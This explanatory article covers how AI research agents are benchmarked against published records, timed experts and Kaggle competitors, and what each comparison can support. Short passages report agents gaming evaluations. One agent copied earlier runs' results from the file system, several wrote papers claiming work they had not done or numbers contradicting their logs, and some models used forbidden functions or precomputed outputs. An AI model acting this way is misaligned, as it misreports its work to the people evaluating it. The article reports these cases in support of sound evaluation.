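# Comparing AI research agents with expert-built baselines: budgets, tuning, repeated runs and summary tables

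## What is being compared, and three different claims

An AI research agent is a language model running inside a program loop that writes, runs and revises machine-learning code without step-by-step human direction. Someone gives it a dataset and a measure of success, and some hours later it returns a trained model. Researchers compare that model with baselines, which are other methods or models, and several recent comparisons favour the agent. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that its system, AgentNAS, outperformed published baselines, including networks that experts had designed for the task, on 11 of 17 tasks. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) found that agents beat the best published human result on four of 20 tasks taken from machine-learning papers. A month later, the agent in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026)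 beat the best published human result on six.

Other results are much weaker. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test in which agents had to invent a training technique. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the gain from a technique that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. These results don't contradict the stronger ones, because the baseline and the resources available to each side differ from case to case.

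### From task description to graded model

According to *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), an agent starts each AIRS-Bench run with a task description, a training dataset, test inputs without their answers, and 24 hours on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The agent has to write code that trains a model and saves the model's predictions for the test inputs in a file.

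What happens in those 24 hours depends on the scaffold, the program around the language model that controls what the model sees, what it may run and which attempts survive. Many scaffolds descend from AIDE. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises AIDE's loop. The language model drafts a few complete programs. The scaffold executes each one, and a language model reads the printed output to determine whether the program crashed and, if not, what validation score it reached. A crashed program goes back for debugging, up to a fixed number of times. Otherwise the scaffold takes the best working program so far and prompts the model for one change to it. When time runs out, the scaffold submits the program with the highest validation score, and grading code compares its predictions with the hidden answers.

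Some loops are simpler. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), the agent makes one change to a training script, trains for five minutes, and reverts the change unless the validation score improves. It repeats this about a hundred times.

The scaffold can affect an agent's results considerably. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. With the same language model, GPT-4o, one scaffold earned a medal in 8.7% of attempts, another in 4.4% and a third in 0.8%. A comparison of GPT-4o with anything else would therefore mean little unless it named the scaffold.

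Validation data are labelled examples that the agent keeps out of training and uses to judge its own attempts. Test data stay hidden until the end. The separation matters because every score depends partly on luck, and the highest of many scores is likely to be a lucky one. Suppose 30 candidate models all classify 80% of cases correctly in the long run, and the agent scores each on 500 validation examples. Chance alone would give those scores a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If the candidates' errors were independent, the highest score would typically be between 83% and 84%, but that model would score about 80% on fresh test data.

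Real candidates are scored on the same examples, so they share much of the random error in their scores. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the resulting inflation in their own automated machine learning tool, which had been choosing its best candidate directly on the test data. The inflation was only 0.27 accuracy points, about a fifth of what the formula for independent errors predicts. The gap between validation and test can matter more for agents. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which choosing the final submission by test score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points over choosing by validation score. Choosing by test score isn't legitimate, but the difference shows how often the validation score picks the wrong program. Their remedy is to use 80% of the labelled data to train the models, 10% to guide the search, and the last 10%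 only to choose the winner.

A run is one complete execution, from start to submitted model. Two runs of the same agent on the same task rarely give the same result, because the submitted model's initial weights, the order of the training examples and the text the language model produces all vary by chance. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, and repeating the work with new seeds shows how much results vary by chance. Foster and colleagues ran each agent ten times per task, while Jeong and colleagues ran theirs once, with seed 42, for their main tables.

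A budget limits the resources a method may use. It can be set in evaluations, GPU-hours, wall-clock time, money or human hours, and these units do not convert into one another. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, gave each method 20 dollars per problem for language model calls. With that same dollar budget, their simple methods finished in one to three hours, while the elaborate one took about ten.

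### The baselines an agent may meet

An expert baseline is a method or model that human specialists designed for the task. Neural architecture search (NAS) is an automated search for a network design, usually within a space of designs that people defined beforehand. Hyperparameter optimisation (HPO) is an automated search over training settings such as the learning rate or the number of layers. Random search, its simplest form, tries settings at random and keeps the best. Many tables also include a plain default, which is a well-known network that nobody adapted to the task.

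The size of an agent's advantage depends on which baseline it is compared with. On an image task called Spherical, Jeong and colleagues list an error of 85.77% for the default network, 67.41% for the expert design, 48.23% for a NAS method and 38.71% for AgentNAS. The agent's error is 28.7 points lower than the expert design's and 9.5 points lower than that of the NAS method, the best earlier automated method. The smaller margin is more informative because the expert design was not the strongest baseline on this task.

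An agent may also be compared with people doing the same task. *SAGE* (2026) compares a fraud-detection agent with three human data scientists, as well as random search, two automated tools and a single call to a language model. *TasteVal* (2026) recruited 24 experts, paid them to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours, and had at least two of them attempt each task under the same compute and time limits.

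### Result, method and parity

"The agent beat the baseline" can mean three things.

The result claim is that the model the agent produced is better than existing models. To support this claim, that model must have a higher test score than the strongest known model on the same data and metric, by more than chance would explain.

The method claim is that the agent searches better than another method given the same resources. Supporting this claim requires repeated runs of both methods from the same starting point under the same budget.

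The parity claim is that the agent matches what a human expert achieves with comparable effort. Supporting it requires results from people who worked on the same task, with a record of their hours, tools and compute.

A result claim can hold while the matching method claim fails. A clear example comes from the search for better numerical bounds in mathematics. AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs with language models, had lowered the bound for a problem called the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues tried ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, and two simple baselines, one of which asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. All three reached 0.3521. The improvement was real, but because simple baselines matched it, it isn't evidence that the elaborate search was needed. When the researchers reformulated the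 problem to cover a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, a far bigger improvement than any of them had made on the original formulation.

In model training, too, an agent can improve on its starting point and still do worse than random search. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods that each had 24 hours to tune a small language model, starting from about 0.991 bits per byte, where lower is better. An agent that could change only 14 settings reached 0.9904, while random search reached 0.9873. Another agent, which used the stronger model Claude Opus 4.6 and could freely edit the training code, reached 0.9770, so the restricted agent's result doesn't apply to agents in general.

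Foster and colleagues added a component that predicts which candidate program deserves a full training run. With the same language model and the same 24 hours, the agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.729, where 1 is the best published result. This supports a method claim, but the agent's average is still below the published models.

Parity with human researchers is a separate claim. If an agent beats a published model after a day of search, we still don't know how well a person would have done in a day, because the published model may have taken anywhere from an afternoon to a year to build.

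### What may differ between two entries

Two numbers side by side in a results table often come from different experiments, and the search budget is the obvious thing to check. AgentNAS evaluated at most 320 network designs per task, while einspace, one of the NAS methods in its tables, evaluated 500 or 1,000, so by that count the agent had the smaller budget. A stated budget may also differ from the real one. Zhang and Zhao found that their tool, nominally limited to 60 seconds, used a median of 120 seconds per dataset, against 62 for its competitor AutoGluon. They then corrected problems that could not be seen in the original results table: they enforced the limit, gave each system an equal share of the machine and stopped selecting on test data. With these changes, the tool's win rate on the datasets they re-ran fell from 59.4% to 34.3%.

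The training recipe is everything about training except the architecture, including the optimiser, learning rate, schedule, augmentation and number of passes over the data. An agent that picks both a new recipe and a new network may win because of either. To separate the two, the molecular study also runs the same agent with architectural changes banned. How much anyone tuned the baseline's recipe matters just as much. Increasing model size is another easy way to improve results, so *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rejects any submission with more trainable parameters than a set ceiling. It also locks shared settings such as batch size, so that the agent and every baseline train under the same ones.

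The amount of data can also differ, sometimes to the agent's disadvantage. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reserved a fifth of the training data for steering and selection, while the published baselines could use all of it.

Prior knowledge is harder to see. A language model has learned from much of the research literature, and its prompt may supply more knowledge. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve matched its published result in three out of three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, and in one out of three without them. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) traces a language model's apparent advantage to the good default configuration it started from. Classical search starting from the same configuration caught up within a few evaluations.

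Finally, tables differ in how many runs each result is based on and in which statistic they report, such as the mean or the best run. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) reports the best of eight trials. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), GPT 5.5 had the highest mean over five runs on the graph-learning task, but Opus 4.6 had the best single run.

### Reading scores and highlighted tables

Accuracy on images and error on rainfall forecasts have no common unit. To average over tasks, researchers often convert each result into a normalised score:

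normalised score = (score − start) / (reference − start)

The start is the result of a simple initial solution, and the reference is a result worth reaching, such as the best human entry. If the starting solution classifies 70% of cases correctly, the reference 90% and the agent 85%, the agent's normalised score is (85 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.75, meaning it has closed three quarters of the gap. A score above 1 means the agent beat the reference, and a negative score means it did worse than the starting solution. The same formula works for errors, where lower is better, because both differences change sign. Owen and Bye's 15% is a score of 0.15 on this scale.

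Benchmarks fix the two anchors differently, so their scores are not interchangeable. MLRC-Bench puts the top human participant at 100. MLS-Bench puts the best baseline at 0.5, which on most other scales would mean halfway to the reference. AIRS-Bench sets zero at the worst score among all agents. Before scaling, it also applies a logarithm to each result's distance from the theoretical optimum, so that gains near the optimum count for more. For example, if the start is 90% accuracy, the reference is 99% and the optimum is 100%, an agent at 95% scores 0.56 without the logarithm and 0.30 with it.

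Many papers also print the raw results with highlighting. This example uses invented error rates in per cent, so lower is better.

| Task | Default network | NAS method | Expert model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 24.0 | 21.0 | <u>19.5</u> | **17.0** |
| Heart signals | 12.0 | 9.0 | **8.0** | <u>8.1</u> |
| Audio | 40.0 | <u>35.0</u> | 38.0 | **30.0** |
| Text | 6.5 | **6.2** | 7.0 | <u>6.4</u> |
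| Average rank | 3.75 | <u>2.25</u> | 2.50 | **1.50** |

The table is read row by row, with the best result on each task in bold and the second best underlined. The last line gives each method's average rank across the tasks. The agent came first, second, first and second, so its average rank is (1 + 2 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.50. The method with the lowest average rank wins, but ranks ignore the size of the gaps, so the expert's lead of 0.1 points on heart signals counts as much as the agent's lead of 2.5 on images. Jeong and colleagues report average ranks over ten of their tasks, with 1.50 for AgentNAS and 3.60 for the expert designs.

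### Three views of the proper standard

Researchers compare agents against three different standards. Some use published results. Lupidi and colleagues take the best figures in the literature, and *EurekAgent* (2026) uses a public leaderboard, taking the upper end of the range wherever a competitor reported several runs. This takes little effort and compares the agent with the strongest work on record, regardless of the resources behind that work. Others use measured human effort, as in *TasteVal*, because only people working under known limits can show what an expert would have done in the agent's place. A third group, including Ferreira and colleagues and Gideoni and colleagues, re-runs every method under the same budget, arguing that a search method deserves credit only for what a simpler one could not have found with the same resources.

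## Published results as the standard

Someone who needs a forecasting model wants the most accurate one available and has no reason to care how many GPU-hours went into it. An agent is useful to them if its model beats the best published result, usually called the state of the art or the record. The record is also a demanding standard. Researchers have good reason to tune their own method well, because a higher number makes their paper easier to publish. Anyone who re-runs that method as a baseline for a new agent has the opposite incentive, and even a scrupulous team can pick a bad learning rate for code it didn't write. Copying the number from the original paper avoids this problem and requires no new runs. It also seems to be enough for a result claim, which concerns only the finished model.

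### Three benchmarks built on published results

To build AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues started from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a site that collected results from machine-learning papers, and kept datasets with a record from 2020 or later. For each one they confirmed the number in the cited paper, checked that the metric and data split matched, and updated the record if they found a better score. This gave about 100 tasks, from which they chose 20 that kept the agents' average scores and ranking close to those on the full set. Agents get no baseline code, and the prompt includes neither the record nor the method behind it.

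The 14 agents in the original test combined three scaffolds with six language models: GPT-4o, o3-mini, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, CWM and Devstral. Each agent had at least ten runs per task. Agents beat the record on four tasks, counting any task where at least one run did so. Only 1.58% of all results beat a record. More than 40% of submissions were invalid, and the average normalised score was 0.24.

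Newer agents do better, but some of the progress on AIRS-Bench may come from hardware. Hambardzumyan and colleagues beat six records with an agent that used Gemini 3 models. Their standard setup has eight H200 processors, while the original test allowed one. On a set of Kaggle competitions, their agent's average percentile after 24 hours was 72 with eight processors and 57 with one.

MLRC-Bench uses seven competitions held at machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2024, on problems such as predicting rainfall from satellite data or making a model forget part of its training data. The agent receives working starter code and may edit only the folder that holds the method. It scores 0 if it matches the baseline in that code and 100 if it matches the top human participant. Zhang and colleagues ran five language models in the same scaffold, usually for five hours per trial. The average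 scores were 9.3 for Gemini-exp-1206, 6.3 for Llama 3.1 405B, 5.4 for GPT-4o, 4.2 for o3-mini and −5.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rainfall prediction supplied two thirds of Gemini's total, and Gemini averaged 3.7 on the other six tasks. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about current agents.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) builds its tasks from five papers, filtered from 1,387 prominent conference papers from 2025. It keeps the data, evaluation scripts and baselines from each paper's code but removes the method the paper proposed. The agent has to beat the strongest remaining baseline, and the removed method's score is a second, higher reference point. An agent based on GPT-5 had three runs per task, each with 12 hours on one A100 GPU and 10 dollars of language-model calls. It beat the baseline in one of the 15 runs.

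Readers often find that run, on explaining the predictions of time-series models, the interesting one because it also beat the removed method on one of the task's two metrics, by 0.589 to 0.463. On the other, it scored 0.525, below both the removed method (0.602) and the baseline (0.573). The reported improvement of 11.5% over the baseline is the average of a 31% gain and an 8% loss. Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, with twice the time and money. Both came close to the baseline on the continual-learning task, but neither beat the baseline on any task.

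### Numbers from different experiments

A copied number comes from an experiment with its own hardware, data split, training length and number of runs. The split is the easiest of these to check. Lupidi and colleagues compared splits by hand. Zhang and colleagues used the original competition test set where they could. Otherwise, they made a new split and re-ran the top human solution on it if its code was available. Garikaparthi and colleagues went further and put each removed method back into its repository, where it reproduced the published score with small deviations. This is good evidence that those five records are sound, but it required the re-running that copying numbers is supposed to avoid.

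The baselines in a paper's results table need more caution than its headline result, because researchers want their own method to score high but have no such motive for the methods they are trying to beat. ResearchGym takes its baseline scores from the source papers, so researchers' incentives give a reason to trust the higher score, from the paper's own method, but not the baseline score that the agent has to pass. The same caution applies to other tables with copied baselines, including those for AgentNAS.

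None of the three benchmarks matches the hardware or training length behind the published numbers, which can put the agent at a disadvantage. The AIRS-Bench record on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, is 94.2%, from GPT-4 with a special prompt. The agents had to train their own model. The newest one stored on their machine dated from 2021, and although they could download others, GPT-4's weights aren't public. The agents' average normalised score was 0.01. An excellent human researcher with the same materials might not have done much better.

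The number of attempts usually favours the agent. AIRS-Bench ran 14 agents at least ten times each, so it compares one published number with the best of 140 or more. Zhang and colleagues report the best of eight trials. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six newer agents on six tasks, using models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and DeepSeek 4 Pro. They ran each agent with and without a library of reference papers, and ten of the 72 configurations reached or passed the record. But an agent could submit up to ten solutions and see the test score of each, and the results table gives the highest. Eight of the ten successes were on one task, classifying emotions in short texts, where the agents beat the record by 0.3 to 1.2 points. Picking the best of up to ten test scores could account for some of that lead.

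### Records that were easy to beat

The four original AIRS-Bench successes look less impressive next to the methods behind the records.

| Task | Record | Method behind the record | Agent | Agent's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relation between sentences (SICK) | 90.5% | One fine-tuned RoBERTa model | 93.1% | RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v3-large combined |
| Similarity of sentences (SICK) | 0.85 | RoBERTa-large with a new loss function | 0.89 | Three language models combined |
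| What a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 0.85 | T5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.88 | DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned |
| Ride-share forecasting (error, lower is better) | 1.185 | General forecasting model, not trained on these data | 1.153 | Small recurrent network trained on these data |

The WinoGrande record dates from 2020, and the agent beat it by ordinary fine-tuning of a language model released in 2021. In the forecasting task, the agent's network had trained on the dataset, unlike the record holder. On both SICK tasks, the agent combined several models, a standard way to gain accuracy. Yang and colleagues also found that the best method was an ensemble in all ten configurations that reached a record. Researchers often leave ensembles out of their papers because they want to show what one new idea contributes. They tune their method, but the published number may still be well below what they could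 have reached by aiming only for a high score.

Choosing recent records helps only partly. Yang and colleagues accepted only tasks with a record from 2022 or later. The emotion classification task had a record from 2026 but the fewest published methods, 24, while three other tasks had 75 or more. No agent reached the record on a link-prediction task with 27 methods, so having few published methods doesn't guarantee an easy win. Still, a new record on a dataset that few people work on may be weaker than an old one on a popular dataset. Lupidi and colleagues write that the current record has become harder to find because the number of papers is growing and no common platform collects their results.

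An agent's measured success can depend heavily on which published results serve as the baseline. GPT-5 beat the baselines in 7% of runs on ResearchGym. In *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), which also draws its tasks from research repositories, an agent using GPT-5 improved on the published baseline in 49% of runs under the longer time limit. The scaffolds and time limits also differ, so the gap isn't due to the baselines alone. The gains in *DeltaML-Bench* were also concentrated in a few tasks. Depending on the agent and time limit, the five best of its 48 tasks accounted for 58% to 98% of the total improvement, and the median task showed no improvement in six of eight configurations.

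### Solutions the model may have seen

Published records come with papers, and often with public test answers. Access to the answers would invalidate even a claim about the result. Lupidi and colleagues remove them from the agent's copy of the data, but the datasets are public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The prompt names the source and the agent can switch on its internet access, so it could download the answers. There is no sign that the winning agents did this, but Claude Code took a shortcut during early testing of ResearchGym. It searched the file system, found results from earlier agents' runs and copied them into its workspace. Garikaparthi and colleagues isolated the workspaces before the final runs.

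Knowing the published method is less serious, because a model that scores higher is better whether or not the agent got the idea from a paper. Exposure matters when someone cites the result as evidence that the agent can invent methods, and the benchmarks guard against it in different ways. AIRS-Bench leaves the method out of the prompt, but the language model may already have learned it in training. Zhang and colleagues argue that the code of competition winners is often not public, but the winners do write reports, and an agent could learn the main idea from one. ResearchGym has the strictest rules. Its papers probably appeared after the tested models' training data ended, its web search stops at October 2024, and it blocks 160 addresses related to the papers. These measures will stop working as newer models train on text from 2025.

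Three experiments tested whether showing agents a human solution helps. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the ideas of top competitors, its average score fell from 5.4 to 3.5. On ResearchGym, a short description of the removed method raised the GPT-5 agent's result on one task from 49% to 83% of that method's score, but the agent still didn't beat a baseline on any task. Yang and colleagues supplied papers and code, and the agents opened only 5.4% of the references. Results improved in 20 of 36 comparisons, got worse in 15 and stayed the same in one, about what chance would produce.

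These experiments show that agents make poor use of material they are given. They can't show how much the agents rely on papers in their training data, because the agents had that knowledge with or without the extra material. Yang and colleagues looked for traces of that knowledge in the agents' finished methods. They divided 327 published methods into modules, listed the options for each module, and counted the modules in which an agent's method differed from the nearest human one. In 45.3% of cases no module differed, and only 3.2% of methods didn't fit into the human design space at all. A match doesn't prove copying, since the comparison ignores details such as hyperparameters and a competent newcomer might make the same standard choices. But these results give little support to the idea that these agents invent new kinds of methods. The successful ResearchGym run is a better example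 of invention, because its method differed from the removed one.

Researchers can avoid exposure altogether by using unanswered questions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, collected 15 unpublished research directions from ten scientists and had nine agents write a follow-up paper on each. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent hadn't done or reported numbers that conflicted with its logs. But an unanswered question has no published result to beat, so an automated judge had to grade the papers against the scientists' criteria. Owen and Bye's test with a recently published technique was a compromise, since it kept a human result for comparison.

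### Which claims a record can support

A published record can support a result claim if the test answers stayed hidden. The first SICK task probably qualifies. Its test set has about 4,900 sentence pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the agent beat the published score by 2.6 points. That lead is hard to explain by chance, even though it comes from the best of 140 runs. The agent's classifier is therefore better than the published one, even if the published one was modest.

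The same result can't support a method claim. The agent had 24 hours per run and a collection of pretrained models, and nobody tested whether random search over the same models would also have reached 93.1%. The result can't support a parity claim either, because the researchers who set the record may never have tried to get the highest possible score. Failures are just as hard to interpret, because an agent that misses a record may be a poor researcher or may have lacked the model used to set it.

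## Human competitors and timed experts as the standard

The direct way to test a claim that an agent matches human experts is to hire researchers, give them the agent's task, machine and deadline, and grade their work and the agent's with the same code. The result also helps someone with a project and a fixed amount of time choose between a person and an agent.

*Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) uses a single expert reference score for each of its twelve tasks, and on seven of them at least one of eight language models had a higher average. Without scores from other experts, we can't tell whether those models would beat most specialists. A larger group makes it possible to rank an agent among experts, as METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, did for the language model DeepSeek-V3. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation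 Results* (2025), the model achieved about as much in eight hours as an expert at the 24th percentile, so roughly three quarters of the experts did better.

### RE-Bench

The experts in that comparison had worked on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems that METR released in 2024. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems, and the table below summarises them.

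| Problem | Task | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning speed | Make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its behaviour | Running time |
| GPU kernel | Write a fast GPU program that computes running sums | Running time |
| Scrambled embeddings | Repair a language model whose table of word representations is out of order | Prediction error on web text |
| Scaling law | Predict the best model size and training length for a large run, using only runs less than a fiftieth as large | Error of the chosen model plus error of the prediction |
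| Restricted architecture | Build a text-prediction model without division or exponentiation | Prediction error on web text |
| Chatbot | Fine-tune the small version of GPT-2 to answer questions | Win rate against two other versions of GPT-2 |
| Rust programming | Write prompts and a scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve programming problems | Share of 175 problems solved |

METR recruited 61 experts from its staff's professional contacts, applicants for a research job at METR, and graduate students it approached. It matched them to problems in their own fields, and they made 71 eight-hour attempts. They worked over a remote connection in almost the same computing environment as the agents. They could also ask language models for help, which Kwa and colleagues note may have raised their scores.

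RE-Bench normalises scores so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. For the two speed problems, the scale is logarithmic. If the starting script takes 300 seconds and the reference solution takes 100, a script that takes 173 seconds scores 0.5. One that takes 33 seconds scores 2, because it is about three times as fast as the reference, which is itself three times as fast as the starting script.

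Wijk, Lin and colleagues, who introduced RE-Bench in 2024, report that 58 of the 71 expert attempts (82%) scored above zero and 17 (24%) matched or exceeded the reference solution. METR gives the average expert score after eight hours as 0.64. An agent could therefore miss the reference solution and still do better than a typical expert, which is another reason to compare agents with a group of experts rather than a single reference score.

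With only 71 attempts, the 24% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Each problem had only about ten attempts, so a lead of a few hundredths over the average expert would mean little.

### Why the leader changes with the time allowed

METR scored each expert after two hours and again after eight, but it ran DeepSeek-V3 for half an hour at a time and kept the best result, so a two-hour budget meant four separate runs and an eight-hour budget meant 16. To estimate human results over longer periods, METR counted the best of two experts' sessions as 16 hours of work and the best of four as 32. It left out the scaling-law problem because agents often did well on it by guessing numbers luckily, and many short runs would have given them many guesses.

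In the original 2024 comparison, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

Speed explains the agents' early lead. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, who first have to understand the problem. *PaperBench* (2025) reports a similar pattern in reproducing the results of research papers. Its eight human participants had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. OpenAI's o1 was ahead in the early hours, but people overtook it after 24 hours. Human scores rose slowly at first, perhaps because people were still trying to understand the paper. The comparison favoured people in one respect, since their score was the best of three attempts.

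The experts' lead at 32 hours on RE-Bench is also partly due to keeping only the best result from several attempts. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of four attempts is on average 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.8 above and the best of 64 is 2.3 above. Between eight and 32 hours, an agent that works in half-hour runs goes from 16 attempts to 64 and gains a little over half a standard deviation, while the experts go from one attempt to four and gain a full standard deviation. The experts' scores would therefore rise over this period even if no individual got any better with more time.

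One person working for 32 hours might do better than the best of four newcomers working eight hours each, because that person would have to learn the problem only once. They might also spend all 32 hours on a bad idea. RE-Bench has no 32-hour sessions, so it can't show which is more likely. METR also asked its experts to get a good result by the two-hour mark, and warns that this may have lowered their scores at both two and eight hours.

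### Newer models on RE-Bench

The agents in these comparisons used models from 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the highest AI score on RE-Bench was 0.61 at the end of 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 1.13 a year later (Gemini 3 Pro), though the later score covers five of the seven problems.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists success rates based on METR's logs. A run counts as a success if it reaches the average score of the experts who worked on that problem for seven to nine hours. If expert scores were spread evenly around their average, a randomly chosen expert would pass about half the time, so a 50% success rate roughly indicates parity with the experts.

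| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 performs well above the average expert of 2024 on eight-hour problems. The measure also has almost no room left to distinguish later models.

Gemini 3 Pro's results show why the choice of measure matters. Its average score of 1.13 is above the reference solution's, but it passed the average expert's score, a lower threshold, in only 35% of METR's runs. The two figures come from different sets of problems and possibly different scaffolds. Averages can also hide failures. Epoch AI puts the highest possible score at about 2.5 on two of the problems, and one score of 2.5 with four of 0.79 would also average 1.13.

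High scores also need a check for cheating. METR has seen models use functions that a task forbids, or store results in advance so that their code appears to run faster. Its staff briefly reviewed some DeepSeek-V3 runs by hand and found no cheating.

Outscoring the experts on RE-Bench is weaker evidence about research as a whole. Epoch AI notes that the problems give quick, clear feedback and involve few parallel tasks, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. In a forecasting study by METR (2025), AI experts and professional-level forecasters agreed that scores above human level on RE-Bench would be little evidence of whether AI progress was about to accelerate. Many already expected agents to saturate the benchmark by 2027. Better-than-human results on month-long, open-ended projects would have changed their forecasts more.

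### Experts who are new to the task

A hired expert who knows the field but has never seen the code can take much longer than someone who maintains it. Kwa and colleagues timed maintainers and outside contractors on five real problems from one of METR's own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one problem, a maintainer produced a ready-to-use change in 20 minutes, while a contractor took 113 minutes and the result still needed corrections. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers' times.

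So an agent that matches hired experts has matched capable newcomers to the code, and a researcher who has worked on that code for a year might still be much faster. The gap between newcomers and experienced researchers is probably smaller on RE-Bench, whose problems are self-contained and need little background knowledge. The gap would matter more if someone used a RE-Bench result to argue that an agent could replace a member of an established team.

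Pay also affects human results. On a separate set of software tasks, METR paid people for successful attempts and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues found that this encouraged some of them to guess, or to give up early and move on to an easier task. When the researchers applied their measure for agents to these people, the task length at which people succeeded half the time was about an hour and a half, although they could work for up to eight hours. The researchers consider this figure artificially low. An agent has no other task to move on to, so the same failure rate can have different causes in people and agents.

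### MLE-bench and its medals

Kaggle provides far more human competitors than any laboratory could hire, and they choose which contests to enter. To build MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 completed competitions. They excluded contests organised by Kaggle's users, which get less scrutiny, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. The 75 they kept had paid out almost two million dollars in total, so the leading teams had reason to work hard.

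An agent has 24 hours to produce its predictions. Grading code scores them and finds where they would have placed on the competition's final leaderboard. Kaggle has a public leaderboard, which shows scores during the contest, and a private one that decides the result. Chan and colleagues use the private one because some entries had overfitted to the public one.

An agent earns a medal if its place would have earned one under Kaggle's rules, which depend on the number of teams.

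| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 teams |

A bronze medal requires beating 60% of the field in a contest with 200 teams (80th place) and 90% in a contest with 1,000 teams (100th place). The sliding scale is supposed to make a medal equally hard to win in any contest. That would work if small contests attracted stronger fields, but a list of final scores isn't enough to confirm that they do.

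Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. The agent therefore trains on less data than the human teams had and is graded on different examples. The researchers checked that Kaggle's sample entries and gold-medal solutions scored about as expected on the new test sets, so the comparison should be reasonable on average. It can be less reliable for individual contests. One contest, on finding structures in kidney images, had only eight training images, so agents train on five and are graded for medals on the other three.

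The agents might also have learned the winning solutions from the internet. Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each contest's page and its five most popular discussion posts, and found no link between familiarity and the agent's results. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the contests harder to recognise, and the medal rate hardly changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. Finally, they used a plagiarism detector to compare the winning code with popular public solutions and found no copying. These checks are reassuring about GPT-4o, but the researchers say they don't guarantee the same for later models.

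### What a medal leaves out

A Kaggle leaderboard lists scores but doesn't record the work behind them. Contests often last weeks or months, and a high-ranking entry might represent ten hours of one person's work or hundreds of hours by a team. Competitors can use Kaggle's free GPUs or their own, more powerful machines. Many can submit up to five entries a day and see a public score for each, while agents in MLE-bench can check only whether their file has the right format. An agent's medal can therefore support a claim about the score it achieved, but not a claim that it matches human competitors under comparable conditions.

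Old contests give the agent another advantage, because it can use methods and pretrained models that didn't exist when the human teams competed. The medal counts suggest this may matter. The best agent in the original test, based on o1-preview, won gold in 9.4% of its attempts, silver in 4.1% and bronze in 3.4%. In a contest with 1,000 teams, Kaggle awards 12 gold medals, 38 silver and 50 bronze, so an agent at the level of a good human competitor should collect far more bronze than gold. This agent usually won no medal, but more than half the medals it did win were gold, as one would expect if newer tools had made some old contests easy. Changes to the test sets could also have contributed, and the two explanations are hard to separate without re-running the human solutions.

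Comparisons with individual competitors have similar problems. Kaggle's highest title, Grandmaster, requires five gold medals, and the o1-preview agent won an average of seven across the 75 contests. Chan and colleagues mention this comparison but add that some of the contests never awarded medals and that the agent had newer technology. The agent also entered every contest, with a day for each, while people choose a few and work on them for much longer. Only nine people had won medals in more than 75 contests by October 2024. Matching their total would be remarkable, but they took years to reach it and spent most of that time on contests they had chosen.

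### Scoring by leaderboard position

A medal has a sharp cut-off. In a contest with 1,000 teams, 101st place counts the same as last place. Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-Dojo*, therefore score agents by their position, with a measure called HumanRank:

HumanRank = 1 − (position ÷ number of entries)

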